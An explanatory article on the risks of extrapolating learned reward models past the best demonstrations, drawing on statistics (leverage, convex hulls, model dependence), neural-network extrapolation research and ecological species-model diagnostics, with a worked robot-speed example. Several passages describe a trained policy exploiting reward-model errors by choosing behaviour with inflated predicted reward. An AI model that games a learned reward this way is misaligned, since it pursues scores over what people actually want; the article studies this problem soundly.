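# Hazards of extrapolating learned rewards beyond the best human demonstration

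## What does it mean to go beyond the best human demonstration?

A reward model is a function that scores behaviour. Engineers fit it to evidence of what people want, usually recorded examples of a task or judgements about which of two results is better, and then train an AI system to behave in ways that score highly. They use reward models for robots and chatbots because it is hard to write a rule by hand that scores a tidy kitchen or a helpful answer. The difficulty arises when training succeeds well enough that the system does things nobody demonstrated or judged. The reward model's scores for this behaviour are extrapolations, or predictions for cases outside the data. Statisticians, ecologists and toxicologists have studied such predictions for decades.

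### From demonstrations to a trained system

A demonstration is a recorded example of a person or system doing the task, such as a person steering a robot arm towards a cup or writing a good reply to a question. A policy is the rule a trained system uses to choose its actions. Formally, it gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the prompt and the action is the reply.

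The most direct way to use demonstrations is to copy them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls this behaviour cloning, in which the engineer fits a policy that reproduces the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses the recordings to infer a reward function that would explain them. A second algorithm then searches for a policy that collects as much of that reward as possible. This search is called optimisation, and the usual method is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error.

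Many reward functions can explain the same recorded behaviour. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the ranking-based method T-REX, gives the extreme case of a function that assigns zero reward to everything, which makes any demonstration look optimal. Having a person rank the attempts from worst to best helps, because a single unequal pair is enough to rule that function out. Rankings also take little effort to collect, because most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

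To turn comparisons into scores, engineers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from, every item has a hidden strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as e to the power of a reward r gives the form that reward models use:

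P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

An option has a 50% chance of being chosen over another if their rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is 1 higher, and 95% if it is 3 higher. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change these probabilities. This is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measurement.

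When engineers optimise a language model against a learned reward, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the policy they started with. They measure the movement by the KL divergence, which for a given prompt is the sum, over all possible replies y, of π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y)), where π is the trained policy and π₀ the starting one. If the starting policy picks between two replies with equal chances and the trained policy picks the first 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and infinite if the trained policy produces a reply that the starting policy never would. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

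### Why pass the demonstrator at all?

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, say that imitation learning typically performs no better than the demonstrator. Standard inverse reinforcement learning has much the same limit, because it looks for a reward under which the demonstrator was already close to optimal, and optimising that reward produces performance close to the demonstrator's.

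Demonstrators often perform below their best for mundane reasons. A person who steers a robot arm with a joystick has to switch modes to move it along different axes, so the recorded motion is slow and disjointed, even though the arm could make one smooth sweep. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) used such recordings only to learn what progress towards the goal looks like, and let the robot find its own movements. On a real pick-and-place task, the robot finished in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for plain imitation.

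Outperforming recorded demonstrations is a much weaker achievement than outperforming people. *SpeedTuning* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of taping a box. An operator with a common remote-control rig needs over 15 seconds to cut the tape and stick it on, while a person does it by hand in under 5. On six other tasks, the paper's method made robots more than 2.4 times as fast as the imitation policies they started with. The same gain on the tape task would cut the time to a little over 6 seconds, which is faster than the recordings but still slower than a person.

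The difference between those two achievements affects what people can check. If the joystick was the limit, people already know what good performance looks like, and a better interface could let them provide new demonstrations that cover the learned behaviour. Nobody can provide such demonstrations once the behaviour exceeds what any human can do, though people may still be able to judge the result, depending on the task.

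Imitation only roughly matches the demonstrator's performance, and can fall below or exceed it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. This works much like a majority vote. Players make different mistakes, so the move with the highest probability under the model can be better than any one player's choice. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with simulated experts who each knew only a fifth of a set of invented facts. A model trained on text from 100 such experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly if it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers according to their probabilities, it stayed near the level of a single expert. They also found that an imitator can gain when experts write mostly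 about what they know, and that it can combine facts that no single expert knew all of. All of these gains depend on the experts differing from one another, and a majority vote doesn't correct errors that everyone shares.

An imitator can also match its demonstrator in easy conditions but do worse in harder ones. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, had a simulated humanoid pick up a parcel, turn it and slot it into a box. At normal speed, the scripted controller that supplied the demonstrations and the policy trained on them both succeeded every time. At double speed, which the demonstrations included, the controller succeeded in 84% of runs and the learned policy in 53%.

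### Three meanings of "beyond"

Papers on this subject use "beyond the demonstrations" to mean at least three different things, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

The simplest case is an input that the training data never contained. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta et al., 2023) calls this out-of-support, meaning that a region of inputs with zero probability in training has a positive probability of occurring when the system is used. In one of its examples, a robot learns to reach for goals inside a box-shaped region of space and is then given a goal outside it. An ordinary neural network can be arbitrarily wrong on such inputs unless someone builds in further knowledge about the problem.

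Going beyond the demonstrations can also mean combining familiar features in new ways. Suppose a robot has carried light loads slowly, light loads fast and heavy loads slowly, but has never carried a heavy load fast. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) treats the same situation in science, where researchers may want to predict the effect of drugs taken together. Its method recovers the missing combinations only if the true relationship belongs to a suitable class, and the prediction depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the robot's three known cases earn rewards of 2, 6 and 1, respectively. If reward is a factor for speed multiplied by a factor for load, the missing case must earn 3, since going fast triples the reward. If a heavy load tips the robot over at speed, the missing case might earn −20, which nobody could infer from the other three rewards. For a more general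 version of the multiplicative case, Netanyahu and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the error on new combinations is at most a fixed multiple of the training error. They also show that some unseen inputs can be rewritten as new combinations. For example, a speed of 5 is a demonstrated speed of 4 plus a demonstrated step of 1.

The remaining meaning is achieving a better outcome, with a higher total reward than any demonstration earned. In their paper on better-than-demonstrator learning, Brown and colleagues say a policy extrapolates beyond the demonstrator if its expected true reward exceeds the average of the demonstrations, and beyond the best demonstration if it exceeds the highest of them. A policy can do either without encountering unseen inputs. For example, a robot that joins the good first half of one attempt to the good second half of another can outscore both without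 doing anything unfamiliar. A system can also easily encounter unseen inputs and do worse than every demonstration.

### A robot with one dial

Suppose a robot has a dial for its speed, x, which runs from 0 to 10. Its true reward is 10x − x², because the work it gets done grows in proportion to its speed, but breakages grow with the square of its speed. The engineers don't know this formula. They have five demonstrations, at speeds 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with rewards of 0, 9, 16, 21 and 24. They fit a straight line to these by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors, and get 2 + 6x.

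| Speed x | True reward | Line's prediction | Prediction minus truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (demonstrated) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 (demonstrated) | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| 2 (demonstrated) | 16 | 14 | −2 |
| 3 (demonstrated) | 21 | 20 | −1 |
| 4 (demonstrated) | 24 | 26 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 32 | 7 |
| 6 | 24 | 38 | 14 |
| 8 | 16 | 50 | 34 |
| 10 | 0 | 62 | 62 |

By the usual standard, the line fits the demonstrations well. Its R², the share of the variation in rewards that it accounts for, is about 0.96, and no prediction is off by more than 2. The line also correctly predicts that going slightly faster than the demonstrations earns more, since the true reward peaks at 25 at a speed of 5, just outside the data. At a speed of 6, the robot earns 24 and only ties with the best demonstration. Beyond that, it earns less than the best demonstration while the predicted reward keeps rising. At full speed, the line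 predicts a reward of 62, but the true reward is the same as for standing still.

An engineer who had the five rewards might notice that the gains shrink from 9 to 7 to 5 to 3. A curve with a squared term would fit all five points exactly and put the peak in the right place. Rankings alone wouldn't show that the gains shrink. Faster was better in all ten possible pairs, so any increasing function of speed orders every pair correctly, whether it is x, x³ or 2 + 6x. So does a function that rises until 5 and then falls. Testing more pairs from the same range of speeds couldn't distinguish it from a function that rises forever, since both would score 100%.

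However, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that although error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options, comparisons by judges who make mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry formula describes also reveal the sizes of the differences. In the robot's case, such a judge would wrongly prefer speed 0 to speed 1 about once in 8,000 comparisons, and speed 3 to speed 4 about once in 21. With enough repetitions, an engineer could infer from those rates that the gains were shrinking. But the result assumes unlimited data and errors of exactly this form, and it covers only the speeds that people compared. Placing the peak at 5 still requires assuming that the curve continues as it began.

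Brown, Goo and Niekum prove that a policy is certain to beat the demonstrator's average if the best achievable reward exceeds that average by a large enough margin. For a single choice like this one, the margin must be more than twice the largest error of the learned reward, plus a term for imperfect optimisation. The line's largest error is 62, so the margin would have to be more than 124. The best speed beats the average demonstration by only 25 − 14 = 11, so the guarantee does not apply. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a robot that happened to stop at 5 would have done very well. But the largest error is taken over every input, including those nobody has measured.

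A real machine's performance can drop more abruptly than a parabola. Before training any imitator, Enwerem and colleagues ran their scripted controller 64 times at each of several speeds. It succeeded 63 times at normal speed, 64 at 1.5 times normal speed, 58 at double speed, 19 at 2.5 times normal speed and once at triple speed. A straight line fitted to the results at the three slowest speeds would predict about 54 successes at triple speed. Based on these trials, the researchers capped their demonstrations at double speed.

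### Who chooses the point to predict?

The robot's problem resembles any other risky forecast, but it is worse in one respect because an optimiser moves to wherever the predicted score is highest, which in the example is the far end of the dial. A forecaster usually gets the points to predict from elsewhere, such as next year's weather or the next patient to arrive. Those points may also lie far from the data, but nobody selected them for their high predictions.

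Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this situation feedback covariate shift. Their central case is a protein engineer who measures the fitness of some sequences, fits a model to the results, and uses the model to propose a new sequence that should be fitter than any measured so far. The relationship between a sequence and its fitness stays the same, but the distribution of sequences changes. The new sequence depends on the model, and therefore on chance features of the training data, including any that made a prediction too high. The model's errors on the old sequences are therefore a poor guide to its error on the new one.

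In the robot example, the line's errors average out to zero over the five demonstrated speeds. For a whole-number speed picked at random from 0 to 10, the prediction is too high by 17 on average. An optimiser that maximises the line's prediction always picks 10, where the prediction is too high by 62. If the dial went up to 20, the optimiser would pick 20, where the line predicts 122 but the robot's actual reward is −200.

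## How does regression analysis tell that a prediction has left the data?

The engineers can't check the line's prediction at speed 10 without running the robot. But they know which speeds they measured, and regression analysis has several ways to judge from those speeds alone how far a prediction is from the data. The standard tests reject the prediction at speed 10, but they also reject the one at speed 5, where the robot does best.

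### Leverage

Suppose each measured reward contains a random error with variance σ². The linear model is then Y = Xβ + ε, where Y lists the measured rewards, β holds the coefficients and ε holds the errors. Each row of the matrix X describes one demonstration (for a straight line, the number 1 followed by the speed). Least squares gives the estimate β̂ = (X′X)⁻¹X′Y. Different errors would have produced different coefficients, and the variance of β̂ is σ²(X′X)⁻¹. The prediction for a new case x₀ is x₀′β̂, so its variance is

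σ² × x₀′(X′X)⁻¹x₀

The second factor, which statisticians call the leverage of x₀, is the variance of the prediction divided by the variance of the noise. It doesn't depend on the rewards, so the engineers could compute it before measuring any. For a straight line in one variable, it simplifies to 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², where n is the number of data points and x̄ is their mean. For the robot, that is 0.2 + (x₀ − 2)²/10.

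The statistician Dennis Cook used leverage to define a boundary, which he called the independent variable hull. A new point lies outside the hull if its leverage exceeds the largest leverage in the data. For the robot's line, the largest leverage is 0.6, at speeds 0 and 4. *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions* (Conn, Johnson and Boveng, 2015) explains this rule and generalises it to the more complicated models that ecologists use.

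| Speed | Leverage, straight line | Leverage, with squared term | Gap between the two predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (demonstrated) | 0.6 | 0.89 | 2 |
| 2 (demonstrated) | 0.2 | 0.49 | 2 |
| 4 (demonstrated) | 0.6 | 0.89 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 7 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 14 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 281 | 62 |

Cook's rule keeps the robot away from speed 10, but it also excludes the true optimum at 5. An engineer can loosen the rule. JMP's *Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics*, a manual page for a statistics program, describes a version that flags a prediction when its leverage exceeds a chosen multiple of either the largest or the average leverage in the data. Setting the limit at twice the largest leverage, or 1.2, allows speed 5 but excludes speed 6. That is ideal here, but only by chance, because the five measurements give no basis for choosing a multiple of 2 over 1 or 10.

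The squared term that corrects the position of the peak also raises the leverage at speed 5 to 4.6. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the quadratic's prediction at speed 5 has a standard deviation of about 4.3, twice the line's. The true gain from going at speed 5 instead of 4 is only 1, so the noise would obscure it. At speed 10, the standard deviation would be over 33.

Leverage can also be high in the middle of the data. Conn and colleagues point out that, with a quadratic fit, a gap between measurements may lie outside Cook's hull. If the demonstrations were at speeds 0, 1, 9 and 10, the largest leverage in the data would be about 0.8. But the leverage at speed 5 would be 5.4, because four points near the ends do little to constrain how far the curve bends between them.

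### Familiar values in a new combination

Textbooks use the term hidden extrapolation for cases where only the combination of inputs is new, such as a heavy load carried fast. Suppose people tend to drive the robot slowly when its load is heavy, and the six demonstrations have (speed, load) values of (1, 5), (2, 3), (3, 2), (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 1).

A speed of 4 and a load of 4 both occur in the demonstrations, and each is below its maximum. But in a model with one coefficient for speed and one for load, the combination has a leverage of 1.17, while the largest leverage in the data is 0.61. A speed of 5 with a load of 5 has a leverage of 4.17. Checking each variable against its own range would flag neither combination. Leverage detects both because it uses X′X, which reflects how speed and load vary together.

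### Models that agree on the data and part ways outside it

The derivation of leverage assumes that the model has the right form. For the robot's line, the usual 95% confidence interval for the reward at speed 10 runs from about 44 to 80, but the true reward is 0. The interval allows for errors in the line's slope and height, but not for the possibility that the relationship isn't linear.

King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, call this problem model dependence. They define it as the distance between the predictions of two plausible models that fit the data about equally well. The line and the quadratic never differ by more than 2 at the demonstrated speeds, but differ by 62 at speed 10. The political scientist Phil Schrodt suggested that the variance of a prediction was already a good measure of the danger. In *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference*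 (2007), King and Zeng answer that the formula for that variance holds only if the model is correct, so it can't measure how much the prediction depends on the model.

Their own result needs much weaker assumptions. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, and a point x* at the centre of the data. Suppose the models' slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂. Moving from x* to a new point x then changes the first prediction by at most L₁ times the distance, and the second by at most L₂ times the distance. In the worst case the two move in opposite directions, so

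|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − x*| + |g₁(x*) − g₂(x*)|

The last term is small because both models fit the data. For the robot, the line has a slope of 6, the quadratic is never steeper than 10 anywhere on the dial, and the two models differ by 2 at the central speed of 2. At speed 5, the bound is 50 and the actual gap is 7. At speed 10, the bound is 130 and the gap is 62. The proof limits how far two models can disagree at a given distance, but it doesn't show that they will disagree, and an engineer who doesn't know the true slopes can't compute the bound.

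King and Zeng offer two tests of whether a point is too far out, neither of which uses a model. The first checks whether the point lies inside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data. Brooks and colleagues (1988) had already proposed the hull for this purpose in *Characterizing the Domain of a Regression Model*, but computing it was impractical for more than a few variables. With n observations of k variables, the hull can have on the order of n^(k/2) faces, which is 10¹⁵ for 1,000 observations of 10 variables. King and Zeng avoid constructing it by using the fact that a point is inside exactly when it equals a weighted average of the data points, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Standard linear programming software can search for such weights in seconds. In the example with loads, speed plus load is at most 7 in every demonstration.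 The same is true of any weighted average of the demonstrations, so (4, 4) is outside.

The second test uses the Gower distance, which is the difference between two cases in each variable, divided by that variable's range in the data and averaged over the variables. King and Zeng recommend calculating the share of the data that lies within a threshold distance of the point, where the threshold is roughly the average distance between pairs of observations. This identifies points that are inside the hull but in an empty part of it. It can also show that a point outside the hull has close neighbours. For example, (4, 4) is only 0.125 from the nearest demonstrations.

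King and Zeng applied both tests to a data set that political scientists use to study the effects of democracy. A hypothetical Canada that became an autocracy in 1996 but was otherwise unchanged was outside the hull. The data contain many autocracies, but none that otherwise resemble Canada. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside. They then switched every full democracy to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy, one country and year at a time. Of these 5,814 hypothetical cases, 28% were inside the hull. For autocracies becoming full democracies, the share was under 18%, and on average only 2.4% of the data lay near the hypothetical case. Researchers had estimated such effects for decades, mostly without mentioning how few comparable countries they had.

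### Is the hull too strict?

Sambanis and Michaelides (2009) argue in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference* that the hull test is too conservative. In their simulations, more cases fell outside the hull as they added variables or removed observations, even when all the cases came from the same population. They would count a prediction as extrapolation only if the population could not produce the case being predicted.

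In their reply, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), King and Zeng take a sample with the values 0, 1 and 3. If the population follows a Poisson distribution, which gives every whole number from 0 upwards some probability, a prediction at 200 would not count as extrapolation, and if it follows a normal distribution, no prediction would. They also reran the simulations and found that the average distance from a case to its nearest match grew under the same conditions that pushed cases out of the hull, so the data really were sparse. Splitting each of 10 variables into 10 bands gives 10 billion cells, and 1,000 observations leave almost all of them empty. They concede that their test may be too strict for someone who knows the population and the form of the model, but add that this is rare.

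The reply is stronger for a learned reward. Sambanis and Michaelides's criterion makes most sense when new cases come from the same population as the old ones. An optimiser's choices don't come from the population of demonstrations, so even a well-justified belief about that population would not describe them.

The trouble with many variables gets much worse at the scale of modern machine learning. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of N earlier ones unless N exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions. This happens because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary, a reason also given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization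 via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020). The outermost 5% of the radius contains about 10% of a disc's area but over 99% of a 100-dimensional ball's volume.

The problem remains even when a trained network compresses the inputs. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and a network already trained on it that represents each image by 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. That share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Whether a new point falls inside the hull depends largely on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. This dimension can be high even if the data vary in only a few ways, because a curved one-dimensional path can wind through all the dimensions.

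Image classifiers work well on test images outside the hull of their training set, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull doesn't predict failure, and call for better definitions of extrapolation. The hull is therefore nearly useless as an alarm for images or text, because almost every input would set it off, including harmless ones. Distance from the hull could still matter. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also describes all test images in image classification as outside the training set's hull, but calls the extrapolation limited. A strong optimiser may produce an output far outside the hull in one direction, whereas an ordinary new photograph is slightly outside in many.

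### What neural networks do away from the data

Cook's rule also fails in large networks, because X′X has no inverse when a model has more coefficients than data points, as most neural networks do. Engineers who want to calculate leverage for a reward model therefore use a smaller set of learned features. A more direct approach is to study what networks predict far from their data.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Such a network is made of linear pieces, but in principle it could still bend many times beyond the data. They prove that the predictions of very wide two-layer networks instead approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin, with the deviation in slope shrinking in proportion to 1/distance. In experiments with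 networks of various depths and widths, they fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range and got an R² above 0.99 every time. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, however well they had learned them inside the range.

The robot's rewards rise by 3 between speeds 3 and 4. A network that continued at that slope would predict a reward of 42 at speed 10, and an optimiser would still choose the highest speed available.

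Xu and colleagues also found that such a network learns a linear function everywhere if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Errors outside the data are much larger if one feature never varies in training or some features take only negative values. They connect this to hidden extrapolation. In a set of photographs where camels appear only in deserts, some combinations of animal and background are missing, so the network is no longer guaranteed to extrapolate correctly. A network can also extrapolate a curve if its designers build in the right kind of curve. Two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer ones did not, because stacking the units produces higher powers.

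*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports a different pattern in other networks. As inputs move further from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For the robot, with squared errors, that constant would be the average reward of 14. An optimiser would then gain nothing by leaving the demonstrated range, where it can get 24. The two findings come from different networks and kinds of input, so an engineer can't assume the safer pattern without testing for it.

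### What would justify going further?

Every extrapolation method assumes something about what happens outside the data. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, measure how tightly an assumption constrains extrapolation by finding the largest possible difference, at a distance δ from the data, between two functions that satisfy the assumption and agree everywhere inside the data range. This difference is zero for linear functions and 2Lδ for functions whose slope never exceeds L in magnitude. If the engineers knew the robot's reward at every speed from 0 to 4, and knew that its slope never exceeds 10 in magnitude, the reward could be anything from 14 to 34 at speed 5 and anything from −36 to 84 at speed 10. If they knew only that the reward always rises with speed, the possible difference would be infinite.

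Engression can infer more from that last assumption by using the noise. Most regression models add noise after the function, Y = g(X) + η, but Shen and Meinshausen consider noise added before it, Y = g(X + η). Suppose the robot's dial is imprecise, so that at a setting of 4 the robot moves at any speed between 3 and 5, with a median of 4. The best outcome at a setting of 3 is a reward of 24, which is also the median outcome at a setting of 4, so the largest slip must be 1. The best outcome at a setting of 4 is 25. An engineer who knows that reward rises with speed up to this point can conclude that speed 5 earns 25, although nobody set the dial there.

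To exploit this, the method must learn the whole spread of outcomes at each setting, because the average alone would hide the slips. Shen and Meinshausen prove that if the noise is unbounded and the function always rises or always falls, the outcomes inside the data's range determine the outcomes everywhere. If the noise is instead added after the function, the possible error is infinite under the same assumption. They also tested the method on air-quality measurements, training it only on the lowest quarter of values to predict one pollutant from another. Beyond that range, ordinary regression with the same neural networks gave very different predictions from one run to the next. Engression's predictions stayed accurate for some distance, then began to diverge.

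Both conditions are hard to meet for a learned reward. Assuming that reward always rises with speed rules out the peak in advance. And when human judges compare two results, the Bradley–Terry model treats their mistakes as noise added to the difference between the two rewards, after the reward function has been applied. Such mistakes carry no information about behaviour the judges never saw. Slips in the demonstrations might carry some, if someone recorded the intended action as well as the outcome. Shen and Meinshausen show for quadratic models that, unless the noise is added before the function is applied, engression falls back on a straight line, the same kind of extrapolation that caused the robot's problem.

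Later work extends the method but keeps similar assumptions. *Frugal, Flexible, Faithful* (2025) applies it to the effects of treatments outside the range that anyone received, and *ANGLE* (2026) applies it to outcomes that are angles. Both still require a function that only rises or only falls. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) builds the early noise into a language model's architecture. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* addresses hidden extrapolation. If noise shifts weighted sums of the variables, data on each variable separately provide some information about their joint effect. This also fails if the noise comes after the function. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) extrapolates to new combinations of interventions by assuming instead that their separate effects add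 up in a hidden representation.

Smoothness can also justify extrapolation. General-purpose guarantees bound the error on new inputs by the error on familiar ones plus a penalty for the distance between the two distributions, and more data doesn't reduce the penalty. In *Into the danger zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) show that much stronger guarantees are possible for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that a power series describes them around every point. Many solutions to equations in physics and engineering are this smooth. In their experiments on the weight of an aircraft wing and on fluid flow, networks' errors well outside the training range kept shrinking as the training set grew, though more slowly than the errors inside it.

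The guarantee extends further for smoother functions. At one convergence rate, widening every variable's range by 25% requires the function's total roughness, summed over all variables, to stay below a seventh of a fixed limit, and doubling every range requires it to stay below about a fifty-first. Having many variables can help if the later ones affect the result more and more gently. When a function comes from a physical equation, mathematicians can often prove such smoothness from the equation. But nobody has an equation for what people want from a robot or a chatbot, and no finite set of measurements inside the range can establish the required smoothness.

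## How do ecologists decide where a species model can be trusted?

A species distribution model relates records of a species to local conditions, such as temperature and rainfall. Ecologists use it to estimate how suitable other places are, or how suitable the same places will be in a warmer climate. Managers use the resulting maps to choose sites for reserves and anticipate where an invasive species might spread. Elith et al. (2010) point out that people often most need predictions for species whose ranges are shifting, and that models of these species often have to extrapolate. Ecologists can rarely prove that a model will hold outside its data, because they have no equation for where a plant or animal can live. They have therefore developed several measures of how unfamiliar a set of conditions is, and they usually flag or discard predictions beyond some cut-off.

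### The truncated niche

A species' niche is the range of conditions in which it can live. Along one variable, such as temperature, suitability typically rises to an optimum and then falls. If every record comes from the cool side of the optimum, the data show only the rise. Ecologists call this a truncated niche. Charney, Record and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Test of Species Distribution Model Transferability Across Environmental and Geographic Space* that one side of a hump looks monotonic, meaning it only rises or only falls, and a model that continues the trend will extrapolate poorly.

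The robot's demonstrations have the same problem. Speeds 0 to 4 are all below the optimum of 5, so the fitted line is 2 + 6x and an optimiser chooses full speed, which earns nothing. Demonstrations at speeds 6 to 10 would have produced the line 62 − 6x, and an optimiser would have left the robot standing still, which also earns nothing.

Data can cover the full range of every variable and still have a gap where some combinations are missing. Zurell, Elith and Schröder (2012), in *Predicting to new environments*, simulated a species that does best at moderate temperatures and in dense woodland, then fitted two common kinds of model to 1,000 samples with such a gap. A generalised additive model, which fits a smooth curve to each variable, continued its trend into the gap. Boosted regression trees, which add up many small decision trees, held the last known value instead, so their predictions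 were inaccurate where woodland was dense.

The same two methods gave similar maps of where black grouse lived in Switzerland in 2001. Their maps for 2100, under a scenario with 7.7°C of warming, differed substantially, mainly in places whose conditions the data didn't cover. Zurell and colleagues found the smooth model more plausible for the grouse, because they expected the birds to decline gradually towards their physiological limits. They warn against treating this as a general ranking of the methods.

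### Holding the response flat

Some programs replace any value outside the range of the data with the nearest value inside it, so the response stays constant beyond that range. Ecologists call this clamping. With clamping, the robot's line would predict 26 at every speed from 4 upwards, and the overestimate at speed 10 would fall from 62 to 26. Because speeds 4 and 10 would get the same prediction, an optimiser would gain nothing by leaving the demonstrated range, but there would be no penalty for leaving it.

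Clamped machine-learning models tend to overestimate what an organism can tolerate, according to a 2014 review by Merow and colleagues that Charney and colleagues cite. If a species thrives at the warmest recorded site, such a model predicts that it would thrive at any higher temperature too.

Maxent, a widely used program for species models, offers two more cautious settings. One sets suitability to zero outside the data. The other lowers the clamped prediction by its difference from the unclamped one. For the robot at speed 5, this gives 26 − (32 − 26) = 20, and at speed 6 it gives 14. An optimiser would then stay at speed 4, where it earns 24, although it would earn 25 at speed 5. These settings control what the model predicts in unfamiliar conditions, but they don't measure how unfamiliar the conditions are.

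### Is each variable within its range?

Elith et al. introduced what is perhaps the most widely used measure, the multivariate environmental similarity surface, or MESS. *Digital soil mapping including additional point sampling in Posses ecosystem services pilot*, which applies it to a watershed in Brazil, sets out the calculation. For each variable, let f be the percentage of training records with a lower value than the new point. The point's score on that variable is

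- 100 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum), if f is 0;
- 2f, if f is above 0 and at most 50;
- 2 × (100 − f), if f is between 50 and 100;
- 100 × (maximum − value) / (maximum − minimum), if f is 100.

The MESS value is the lowest of these scores. It is near 100 if the point is close to the median on every variable, and negative if any variable is outside its range. Every demonstration is slower than speed 5, so at that speed f is 100 and MESS is 100 × (4 − 5) / 4 = −25, which means the speed is beyond the data by a quarter of their range. At speed 6, MESS is −50, and at speed 10 it is −150.

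The *r.mess* tool in GRASS GIS, a free mapping program, also reports which variable has the lowest score, so a user can see what is new about a place. It can add up the negative scores too, so that being out of range on two variables counts as worse than on one. Ecologists still use MESS, for example in *Assessing the Potential Distribution of Eriocheir sinensis Under Climate Change* (2026), a study of the Chinese mitten crab. As that study explains, a value of zero or more shows only that no single variable is out of range.

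This means MESS cannot detect hidden extrapolation. In six demonstrations, the robot carried heavy loads slowly and light loads fast, with speeds and loads from 1 to 5. A speed of 5 with a load of 5 is far from anything it did, but MESS gives that combination a score of 33, which rates it as more familiar than speed 5 with load 1, a combination the robot did demonstrate. The demonstrated combination scores 0 because no demonstration had a lighter load.

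Mesgaran and colleagues addressed the problem in 2014 with ExDet, short for extrapolation detection, which separates two kinds of novelty. It first adds up how far a point lies outside each variable's range, as a share of that range. At speed 5, this gives −0.25. If every variable is within its range, ExDet then measures the point's Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the data, which accounts for how much the variables vary and how they vary together. A point counts as a new combination if it is farther from the centre than any training point. Speed 4 with load 4 is 1.5 times as far as the farthest demonstration, and speed 5 with load 5 is 3 times as far.

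The second check is closely related to leverage in regression. Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019) show in *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* that with n training points and Mahalanobis distance D, leverage is 1/n + D²/(n − 1). The training point with the largest D therefore also has the highest leverage, so ExDet's check for combinations sets the same boundary as Cook's hull for a model with one coefficient per variable.

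Zurell and colleagues proposed a simpler check called environmental overlap. It divides each variable into bins and treats any combination of bins that contains no training data as new. With five bins each for speed and load, the six demonstrations fill six of the 25 cells. The check correctly flags speed 4 with load 4, but it also flags speed 2 with load 4, which lies inside the convex hull of the demonstrations. With a single bin per variable, the check has the same boundary as MESS, so its strictness depends on how many bins the user chooses.

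### Using the model's own uncertainty

The measures so far use only the inputs, except that Cook's hull also depends on the form of the model. But leverage isn't always well defined for the models ecologists use, which may include smooth curves or random effects. Conn and colleagues therefore define a generalised hull using the variance of the prediction. In ordinary regression, leverage is proportional to this variance. A new place lies outside the generalised hull if the variance of its predicted mean exceeds the largest such variance at any surveyed place. For the robot's line, this is the same as Cook's rule.

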